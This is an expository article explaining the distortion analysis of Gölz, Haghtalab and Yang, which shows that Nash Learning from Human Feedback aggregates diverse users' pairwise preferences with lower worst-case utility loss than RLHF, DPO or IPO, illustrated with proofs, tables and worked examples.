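# Nash Learning from Human Feedback as a low-distortion way to aggregate preferences: the result of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang

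## The model, the two kinds of method and what distortion measures

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers. These judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A training method uses many thousands of these marks to produce a model that gives the better kind of response more often. Most methods treat the marks as noisy reports of one shared standard of quality. But people disagree about what a good answer is. Some want a short answer and others a thorough one, and a joke that pleases one reader may seem a waste of time to another. This raises the question of whether training on users' comparisons serves them well on average when they disagree.

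In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) stated this question mathematically and answered it for the main training methods. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. When they wrote it, Paul Gölz was at Cornell, and Nika Haghtalab and her doctoral student Kunhe Yang were at UC Berkeley.

### Users, utilities and noisy comparisons

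Fix one prompt and a list of m possible responses. Each user attaches to each response x a number u(x) between 0 and 1, the user's utility for it, and users may differ in any way at all. A policy is a probability distribution over the responses (social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, calls it a lottery). Its average utility is the mean over all users and over the responses it produces:

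$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}[u(x)].$$

The training method has no access to the utilities, only to comparisons. The model assumes that each user compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, a formula for noisy choice from 1952. The user prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The number β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, the user picks the better response only 62% of the time, and with no gap, the user picks each response half the time. Gölz and colleagues call β a temperature, which is slightly misleading because a higher β means less noise. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the model to groups of users in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*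 and call β an inverse temperature.

The win rate p(x ≻ y) is the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers x to y. In the basic version of the model, each user answers one question, and the answers carry no labels for grouping users by taste. Even unlimited comparisons therefore reveal only the win rates.

Noise in the answers helps because it makes the win rate depend on how strongly users prefer a response. Suppose 60% of users value x at 0.1 and y at 0, while the other 40% value y at 1 and x at 0. The average utility is 0.06 for x and 0.4 for y. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, x would win 60% of comparisons, just as it would if the majority strongly preferred it. At β = 5, the majority often picks y because its preference for x is weak, while the minority almost never picks x, so x wins only 38% of comparisons. At β = 20, the choices are less noisy and the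 win rate reflects much less of this difference in strength, so x wins again with 53%.

Win rates carry information about average utility because the logistic curve σ is nearly straight around zero. If it were exactly straight, each win rate would give the difference in average utility directly, and enough comparisons would identify the best response. Gölz and colleagues trace the idea to a simpler 2011 model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, in which each user votes for one option with probability equal to the user's utility for it, so the vote totals are unbiased estimates of total utility. The losses in the newer model come from the logistic curve's departure from a straight line.

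With deterministic votes, the loss is much worse. It must grow with the number of options m, at least on the order of √m, even if the voting rule can randomise and each user's utilities add up to 1. An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 responses and ten equally large groups of users, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. The group behind that favourite may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other users value every response at 0.01, so that their rankings reflect no real preference. Always giving that favourite would then yield an average utility of 0.109. The lottery yields at most 0.019, which is worse by a factor of almost six. With 10,000 responses and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

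### The benchmark

Training starts from an existing model, the reference policy π_ref, and developers limit how far it may move. In the mathematical model this limit is a budget τ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\le\tau .$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, a policy that always gives the same one of them has a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10. A budget of at least log(1/q), where q is the smallest probability in the reference policy, allows every policy, so choosing one becomes a pure voting problem.

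Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best average utility within the budget and the average utility that a method f achieves:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;\frac{U^{*}}{U_n(f)},\qquad U^{*}=\max\{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi):\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau\}.$$

Here U* is the best average utility within the budget, n is the number of users who have supplied comparisons, and U_n(f) is the expected average utility of the policy that f returns. The supremum takes the worst case over all populations of users, reference policies and budgets. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half of the best achievable average utility. Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the notion in voting theory in 2006. NLHF has a distortion of roughly β/2 for large β, which is the lowest that any method can guarantee from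 one comparison per user, and RLHF has a higher distortion.

The benchmark policy has to respect the same budget τ as the method. If the benchmark were instead limited to policies no further from the reference than the method's own output, a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would score a perfect 1, because the reference policy would be compared only with itself.

The benchmark policy is chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, but it must be the same for all users. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user, one with utilities (1, 0) for two responses and the other with (0, 1). Any policy shared by all users has an average utility of 1/2, so every method achieves a perfect ratio, including one that always gives the first response and leaves half the users with zero utility. Giving each type its preferred response would raise the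 average to 1.

### RLHF: one reward for everyone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in two steps. It first fits a score, the reward r(x), to each response, on the assumption that all the comparisons came from one Bradley–Terry chooser. The fitted rewards are the ones that make the observed choices most probable, that is, they maximise

$$\sum \log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)$$

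over all comparisons in which x beat y. The second step trains the policy to maximise expected reward within the KL budget. Gölz and colleagues speak of a "mythical user", a fictitious person whose tastes best explain choices that many people with different tastes made. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, skips the separate reward model, and in this setting it ends up at the same policy.

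The mythical user's favourite response is the winner under an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the responses it met in the comparisons, and the Borda rule picks the response with the highest score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly this order. At the best fit, no small change to any single reward can improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives

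$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[p(x\succ z)\big],$$

where μ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. On the right is the Borda score of x. On the left is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for x, and this depends on x only through r(x) and rises with it. So a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

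The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that each response can have its own reward. Ernst Zermelo used the equation in 1929 to score tournaments, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023. Once the KL budget stops binding, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. This tends to be a response that many people moderately approve of, and Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones.

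### NLHF: policies in competition

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) never reduces the win rates to one score per response. It works with the margins

$$M(x,y)=p(x\succ y)-p(y\succ x),$$

which run from −1 to 1. Imagine two players who each submit a policy within the KL budget. One response comes from each policy, and a player's payoff is the expected margin of that player's response over the other. Whatever one player gains the other loses, and the players have the same options, so with best play the game is worth exactly 0 to both. NLHF returns an equilibrium policy of this game:

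$$\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}}\in\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_1,\,y\sim\pi_2}[M(x,y)].$$

Since the value is 0, this policy has an expected margin of at least 0 against every policy within the budget, so none of them beats it head to head.

If the budget does not bind, the opponents include every lottery over the responses, and the condition defines what voting theory calls a maximal lottery. When one response beats each of the others, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on that response. When majority preferences form a cycle, it spreads the probability over several responses. A linear program can find the lottery for a short list of responses, but a language model can produce far too many, so in practice NLHF approaches the equilibrium through self-play, training the policy against versions of itself.

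The voting rule is several decades older than the training method. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, credits it to Germain Kreweras, who had the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who developed the theory in 1984. Others have since rediscovered it under other names. Rémi Munos and colleagues brought the game to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), partly to find a method that suits groups with mixed preferences. Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues then pointed out the connection with voting in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

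### Three responses in a cycle

An invented example with three responses shows how the two methods differ. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. Suppose also that the comparisons cover all pairs equally often and that the KL budget does not bind.

B has the highest Borda score: its average win rate is 55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. RLHF therefore settles on B, although a 60% majority prefers A to B. Working out the fitted rewards shows how this happens. With C at 0, they come to about 0.27 for A and 0.34 for B, and they imply these win rates:

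| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate implied by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 48% |
| B against C | 70% | 58% |
| C against A | 55% | 43% |

The fit matches each response's average win rate exactly but is off by about 12 percentage points on every pair. Some error is unavoidable because one score per response cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

The maximal lottery gives A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. The margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A, so the expected margin of the lottery is

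- against A: (1/7)(−0.2) + (2/7)(0.1) = 0
- against B: (4/7)(0.2) + (2/7)(−0.4) = 0
- against C: (4/7)(−0.1) + (1/7)(0.4) = 0

It ties with each response, and hence with every mixture of them.

The Borda result also depends on which comparisons the developers collected. B's score is high because of its large win over C. If C made up only a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison, with A and B sharing the rest equally, A would average 57% and B 45%, and RLHF would switch to A even though no user had changed their mind. The maximal lottery would not change, because it depends only on the win rates.

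The win rates don't determine the users' utilities, so they can't settle which choice is better for users. Suppose 30% of users rank the responses A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A, 15% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 30% are indifferent. With a very high β, say 200, this population produces the win rates above. If each user with a ranking values the three responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the indifferent users value everything at 0.5, then B is the best response, with an average utility of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the lottery. Now suppose instead that the users who rank A first value B at only 0.05. The win rates stay the same to within a hundredth of a percentage point, but B's average utility falls to 0.415, and A is now best at 0.525, with the lottery at 0.48.

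A method that uses only the win rates must make the same choice for both populations. Borda's worst ratio across the two is 1.27 and the lottery's is 1.10. Always answering A would lower the worst ratio to 1.05, but one can easily construct a third population with nearly the same win rates in which A is the worst of the three responses.

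## The upper bound for Nash learning and the lower bound that matches it

The distortion of NLHF is

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distortion of NLHF and a matching lower bound for every method that gets one comparison per user.

| β | Chance that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | D(β) | Guaranteed share of the best average utility |
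|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

The row with a 1% chance is the paper's own illustration, and the 1% is an assumption about users rather than a measurement. This row corresponds to β = log 99, or about 4.595, which the worked examples below use.

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable because less noisy answers reveal less about how strongly users feel, as in the earlier example of a 60% majority.

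### The upper bound in three steps

The proof starts by replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. Take one user and write t = u(x) − u(y) for the gap between two responses. For positive t the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero. For negative t it bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line that joins its values at t = −1 and t = 0. In symbols,

$$\sigma(\beta t)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\begin{cases}\beta L\,t & \text{if } t\ge 0\\ \beta \ell\,t & \text{if } t<0\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

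Since L is at least as large as ℓ and utilities are never negative, the right-hand side is at most β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)) in both cases. This expression is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over all users leaves only average utilities:

$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(L\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x)-\ell\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(y)\big).$$

Gölz and colleagues call this the linearisation lemma. At β = log 99, the two coefficients βL and βℓ are about 1.149 and 0.49. A response with an average utility of 0.1 can therefore win at most 37% of its comparisons with a response that averages 0.5, however the users' tastes are distributed. If a response wins at least half of its comparisons with another, its average utility must be at least 43% of the other's.

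The next step uses the game. Let π* be the policy with the highest average utility within the KL budget. Nobody knows which policy this is, but it is one of the policies that the opponent in the NLHF game may play. The game has value zero, so the NLHF policy at least ties with π*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}},\,y\sim\pi^*}\big[p(x\succ y)\big]\ge\tfrac12.$$

Finally, average the lemma over the responses that the two policies produce. Linearity helps again, and the result is

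$$0\le\beta\big(L\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})-\ell\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi^*)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi^*)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=D(\beta).$$

The proof applies the lemma once because NLHF competes with π* directly. The Borda rule compares responses through their results against third responses, so the paper's proof for that rule applies the lemma twice and gives D(β)².

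### Budgets and penalties

The proof uses the KL budget only to guarantee that the game has an equilibrium. Any other limit on training, such as one based on the χ² divergence, works just as well if the set of permitted policies is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (every mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted). Without convexity, the proof can fail. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, suppose the only permitted policies were to always give A, always give B or always give C. Each would lose to one of the others, so no policy would at least tie with all its rivals, and the second step would fail.

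In practice, developers rarely set a budget. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with a weight λ that they choose. In the penalised version of NLHF, the payoff to the first player is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_1,\,y\sim\pi_2}[M(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This game is still symmetric, so its value is still zero. If training reaches the equilibrium policy π̃, then against any other policy π

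$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde\pi,\,y\sim\pi}[M(x,y)]\;\ge\;\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The right-hand side is at least zero whenever π is no further from the reference policy than π̃ is. So π̃ at least ties with every such policy, and the last step of the proof still applies. Penalised training therefore guarantees that π̃ achieves at least 1/D(β) of the best average utility *among policies no further from the reference than π̃*.

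That benchmark moves with the penalty. If λ is very large, training hardly leaves the reference policy, and the guarantee compares the result with little besides itself. It ensures that training makes good use of the distance it covers, but not that it goes far enough. The same inequality does give something weaker for more distant policies. If π has a divergence larger by δ, then

$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\tilde\pi)\ge\frac{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)}{D(\beta)}-\frac{2\lambda\delta}{\beta}.$$

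With λ = 0.1, β = log 99 and δ = 1, the extra term is about 0.04.

### A population that single answers cannot reveal

The lower bound comes from a population in which every comparison is a coin flip although one response is much better than the rest. Call this response a. A small minority values a at 1 and everything else at 0. All other users value a at 0 and every other response at some small number ε. Between two responses other than a, every user is indifferent, so the win rate is 1/2. The win rate of a against any other response is also 1/2 if the minority's share q satisfies

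$$q\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-q)\,\big(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big).$$

(In the paper's appendix, the formula that defines the population repeats the minority's share for the majority, but the calculation below it correctly uses 1 − q.)

At β = log 99 and ε = 0.01, the minority makes up 2.29% of users. The average utility of a is 0.0229, while every other response has 0.0098, so a is better by a factor of 2.34. Nash learning can miss this difference because strong preferences have too little effect on the answers. A minority user picks a 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above a coin flip, while a majority user with a utility gap of 0.01 is only 1.15 points away from a coin flip. About 43 majority users therefore cancel out one minority user in the win rates, but it takes 100 of them to have as much utility at stake.

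As ε tends to 0, the ratio approaches L/ℓ, which is D(β). This instance is the worst case that the linearisation lemma allows, because the majority's gaps are where the logistic curve is steepest and the minority's gap spans the whole chord.

If each user answers one question, the answers are only coin flips, and they would look the same whichever response had the role of a. Any method must give at least one of the m responses a probability of 1/m or less. If that response has the role of a, the method returns one of the poor responses with probability at least 1 − 1/m. With the numbers above, this argument forces a distortion of at least 1.40 for two responses, 2.07 for ten and 2.31 for a hundred. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses to most prompts, but a method that chooses among a handful of candidates might do better than D(β).

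The loss in this example is tiny in absolute terms, since even the best response has an average utility of only 0.023. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, raise a related concern. Users in this model compare responses by the difference in utility, while distortion is a ratio, so a response with a terrible ratio can still win many votes. But the same kind of population can also produce a large absolute loss. When ε = 0.35, the minority needed for a tie grows to 40.5%, and the average utility is 0.405 for a and 0.208 for everything else. The ratio falls only to 1.94, and users lose almost a fifth of the utility scale on average.

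### More than one answer per user

With two or more comparisons per user, the lower bound covers only methods that give a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to each of the others head to head, a probability of at most 1/m. This condition is mild, since picking a response uniformly at random meets it. Raising the majority's value for the other responses from 0.01 to 0.0101 extends the proof to this case. Response a then wins only 49.99% of its comparisons, so it is a Condorcet loser, but its average utility is still 2.32 times that of the others.

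NLHF meets the condition because, when the KL budget does not bind, every response to which a maximal lottery gives positive probability must tie with the lottery, and a Condorcet loser cannot. NLHF's distortion therefore stays at D(β) however many questions each user answers. To do better on this population, a method would have to choose a response that a majority rejects in every comparison, based on evidence that the few people who like it like it very much.

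Repeated answers can reveal this. If each user in the population with ε = 0.01 answers the same question twice, independently, the two answers match in 51.1% of cases when a is one of the two responses, and in 50% of cases for every other pair. With enough users, a method could find a from this difference alone.

It still couldn't determine whether to choose a. In the mirror image of this population, 2.29% of users value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest value a at 0.01 and everything else at 0. This makes a the worst response, but two answers per user have exactly the same distribution as before. Three answers per user are enough to distinguish the populations, because users pick a three times in a row 13.6% of the time in the original and 13.1% in the mirror image.

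*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many answers each user must give for leaderboards that rank AI models by users' comparisons. Each sampled user compares the same two models on the same task several times, and the aim is to rank the models by average utility. If g is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, then for a fixed β, on the order of log(1/g) answers per user are necessary and sufficient.

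Their method relies on a way to write a user's utility gap as a series. If p is the probability that this user picks x over y, then

$$u(x)-u(y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac1\beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term p^k is the chance that the user picks x in k comparisons in a row, so k answers from that user give an unbiased estimate of it. With d answers per user, the first d terms can be estimated, and averaging over many users removes the random error. The remaining error is the tail of the series, which shrinks exponentially in d. The more obvious approach fits a utility gap to each user separately, with a cap at 1, and averages the fits. It needs on the order of 1/g² answers per user, because the cap biases the estimates and averaging over more users does not remove that bias.

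The proof that log(1/g) answers are necessary generalises the mirror image. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so d answers per user reveal only the first d moments of p across the population. The utility gap is not a polynomial in p, and Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that have the same first d moments but rank the two models in opposite orders.

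The constant in front of the logarithm depends heavily on β. At β = 1, their bound on the tail drops below 0.01 after 12 answers per user, but at β = log 99 it takes 274. Fewer answers may be enough, because their lower bound shrinks by about 18% with each further answer, while the tail shrinks by only 1%. They also give a randomised version that stops early for most users. It needs only a constant number of answers on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one of their synthetic experiments, although a few users still have to answer many times.

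Existing data contain far fewer repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also depends on a user's answers being independent, but someone who remembers their previous answer may repeat it. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, a user's answers to a repeated question may be perfectly correlated, in which case asking again adds no information.

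Asking each person about different responses can help, even though repeating the same question doesn't. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, or a single choice of the best of three responses, identify the mix of preferences in the population. These results require structural assumptions about users' utilities, such as linearity in known features of the responses. The lower bound makes no such assumptions.

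### Other noise curves and full rankings

The logistic curve is not special here. As Halpern and colleagues point out, win rates can hide the best response under any curve that is not a straight line, even with only two responses. The size of the loss depends on the curve's shape. Write F(t) for the probability that a user picks the response with a utility advantage of t. Both halves of the proof work for any smooth symmetric curve that bends downwards for positive t, and the common value becomes

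$$\frac{F'(0)}{F(1)-\frac12}.$$

For normally distributed noise with the same 1% chance of picking a worthless response over a perfect one, the bound is 1.89 instead of 2.34. If the curve is a straight line, the bound is 1. It grows without limit as the curve approaches a step, where users always pick the response they value more.

Alipour and Goyal keep the logistic noise but change what users submit. Each user ranks all the responses according to the Plackett–Luce model, picking the first with probability proportional to exp(βu), the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. This model implies the same win rates as before, so the upper bound for maximal lotteries carries over. But a full ranking contains many comparisons by the same person, so the lower bound applies only under the condition on Condorcet losers.

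Violating that condition does not by itself make a rule better. Random dictator, which returns the favourite of one randomly drawn user, can give a Condorcet loser a high probability, and its distortion comes close to the number of responses m when β is large. Plurality, which counts only first choices, has a distortion of at least roughly half the smaller of e^β and m.

Rules that use head-to-head results have much lower distortion. The Copeland rule picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests, and its distortion is at most 2D(β). Alipour and Goyal also prove this bound for Borda. For large β, the bound is close to β, about twice the distortion of maximal lotteries.

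Part of this difference comes from randomisation. Alipour and Goyal show that any deterministic rule that sees only the margins, rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Their example is a cycle of three responses with equal rounded margins. These margins do not distinguish the responses, so the labels can always be assigned to make the rule pick the worst one. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability of about one third, and its ratio in this example stays below 2 however large β becomes. The lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can achieve with exact margins is still unknown.

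## The case for pairwise majorities over fitted rewards, and the reply

NLHF is a pairwise-majority method, meaning that it works directly with head-to-head win rates. The distortion results supply an argument for using such a method instead of RLHF:

1. Training should give users a high average utility, and each user's comparisons follow a personal Bradley–Terry model.
2. From one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β).
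3. NLHF guarantees D(β) for every reference policy, every KL budget and every way of choosing the pairs.
4. RLHF's worst case is higher than D(β), and under some conditions it is far higher.

If all of this holds, NLHF gives a better guarantee than RLHF to a developer who knows nothing about the users except their comparisons. The claims about D(β) are settled within the model, but how much worse RLHF is, and when, is disputed.

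### RLHF without a KL limit

When the budget allows every policy, RLHF returns the Borda winner, so it has the distortion of the Borda rule. Gölz and colleagues bound this by applying the linearisation lemma to two responses, the Borda winner x̂ and the response x* with the highest average utility. Write S(x) for the Borda score of x and μ for the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. Averaging the lemma over opponents from μ gives

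$$S(\hat x)-\tfrac12\le\beta\big(L\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\hat x)-\ell\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\mu)\big),$$

$$S(x^*)-\tfrac12\ge\beta\big(\ell\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x^*)-L\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\mu)\big).$$

Since x̂ has the higher score, combining the two lines gives

$$\ell\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x^*)\le L\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\hat x)+(L-\ell)\cdot\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\mu).$$

Borda scores average 1/2 under μ, so the winner's score is at least 1/2. By the first line, AvgUtil(μ) is therefore at most L/ℓ times AvgUtil(x̂). Substituting this bound gives a ratio of at most (L/ℓ)², which is D(β)². The factor is squared because the proof uses L/ℓ twice, first to compare the winner with a typical opponent and then to compare that opponent with the best response.

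Nobody has shown that the loss can be that large for every β, but it can certainly exceed D(β). The following population, at β = log 99, is an instance of the paper's lower bound:

| Share of users | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.77% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.94% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | 0.0307 | 0.0229 | 0.0099 |

Here a ties with b, and c beats b in 50.01% of their comparisons. If 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are b, with a and c sharing the rest equally, results against b decide the Borda scores and c has the highest. RLHF therefore picks c, although a is 3.1 times as good. NLHF never picks c, because a beats c in 50.7% of their comparisons and ties with b.

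For general β, this construction yields a distortion of at least

$$D(\beta)\cdot\max_{0<\gamma<1}\left(1-\gamma+\frac{\sigma(\beta\gamma)-\frac12}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}\right),$$

where γ is the amount by which the first group prefers b to a. The formulas give these worst cases:

| β | NLHF | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
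| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the lower bound on RLHF's distortion approaches β, about twice the distortion of NLHF, while the upper bound grows like β²/4. With full rankings, which compare every pair, Alipour and Goyal's bound of 2D(β) for Borda is tighter than this upper bound once D(β) exceeds 2. Without a KL limit, RLHF's guarantee is worse than NLHF's at every β, but the difference is small for noisy users.

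### RLHF with a KL limit

A KL limit can make the loss much larger, because the trained model may hardly ever be able to give the response that dominates the comparisons. RLHF then has to choose among the other responses with little data on their relative merits.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with three kinds of response, a, b and c. A fraction 10/(10 + e^β) of users value b at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. At β = 10, only 0.045% of users value b. The average utility of a is 0.1, about 220 times that of b, and a beats b in 73% of their comparisons.

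Both a and b almost always lose to c, with b winning 5.0 of every 10,000 comparisons and a winning 3.5. Nearly all of b's wins come from the enthusiasts, who almost always pick b over c but pick a over c only half the time. The majority picks a over c slightly more often than it picks b over c, but not often enough to make up the difference.

Now suppose that c appears in almost all comparisons. The fitted rewards must then match the results against c. If c's reward is set to 0, b's is about −7.6 and a's about −8.0, which implies that b beats a 59% of the time, when it actually does so 27% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces all three win rates, so the fit is less accurate on the rare pair, a and b, so that it can be more accurate on the common ones.

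This error would do no harm if the model could answer c, the best response by far. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b with a probability of almost 1/2 each and c with a tiny probability ε. Always answering a, or always answering b, gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of about log 2, or 0.69. With a limit of 1 on the divergence, the model can move freely between a and b, but if ε is small enough, it cannot give c any noticeable probability. RLHF then trains the model to answer b, which has the higher fitted reward, while NLHF trains it to answer a, which wins the direct comparison.

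The loss in this example is e^β/(10β), which is 220 at β = 10 and 16 at β = 7. At β = log 99 it is only 2.2, less than the 3.15 that RLHF can lose without any KL limit. But the 2.2 understates the risk of RLHF, because the minority in the example is larger than it needs to be. The formula makes it 9.2% of users at this β, though 3.4% is enough to put b ahead of a, which raises the loss to 6.2. If we also lower the majority's value for a and shrink the minority to match, the loss approaches sinh(β)/β, or 10.8. So RLHF's worst case under a KL limit is already several times that of NLHF when users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, and the exponential growth matters for users more reliable than that.

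At β = 10, with the paper's numbers, b gets the higher reward only if c is about 3,100 times as common in the comparisons as a or b. That is implausible for a single response, but c can also stand for many responses that users value equally. The full proof uses at least 4e^β of them, about 88,000 at β = 10, and draws all responses equally often. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce such clusters because one substantive answer can be worded in many ways, and that the number of these wordings in the data has little to do with what people prefer.

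The Borda rule is sensitive to near-copies of a response, while maximal lotteries ignore exact copies. But an inexact copy can still change a maximal lottery, however close it is. Suppose one response beats all others, and someone adds a version that beats it 50.1% of the time and is otherwise the same. The lottery then switches entirely to the new version, though users would hardly notice.

Near-copies can also be handled without giving up rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so crowded responses count for less in the fit. In the example, if a, b and the whole cluster around c each covered a third of the space, the corrected rewards would rank a above b. The correction depends on someone choosing a good measure of similarity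 between responses.

### Pairs that are not drawn independently

In the examples so far, the two responses in each comparison are chosen independently. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β, even when the KL budget allows every policy.

The proof uses a ladder of responses and three equally large groups of users. Everyone values the first response at 1/3. Each later response takes away all the value that the most satisfied group got from the one before and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of that amount. Two thirds of users prefer each step, but the average falls. At β = log 99, the ladder begins like this:

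| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.514 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

If nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted rewards rise from each response to the next, and RLHF picks the last one. That response's average utility tends to zero as the ladder grows. The decline is slow, and at this β a tenfold loss takes a ladder of more than 250 responses. Direct comparisons of distant responses would reveal the problem early, since the first response beats the third 53% of the time. RLHF gives these comparisons little weight because they are rare. NLHF depends only on the win rates, so its bound still holds.

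### Dropping the reward model is not enough

Since DPO skips the reward model, one might expect it to avoid these problems. It doesn't. Its training objective is the same likelihood that RLHF maximises when fitting rewards, with

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

in place of the reward r(x). The best fit therefore implies the same rewards r, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

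RLHF with a KL penalty of weight λ reaches exactly this policy. Like RLHF, DPO would choose b in the exponential example and climb the ladder to the top.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with win rates and does not assume a Bradley–Terry reward. But it maximises the policy's average win rate against a fixed distribution of responses, which is the Borda score. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO, DPO and RLHF give the same result without the KL limit. NLHF differs because it evaluates its policy against every permitted policy rather than a fixed distribution.

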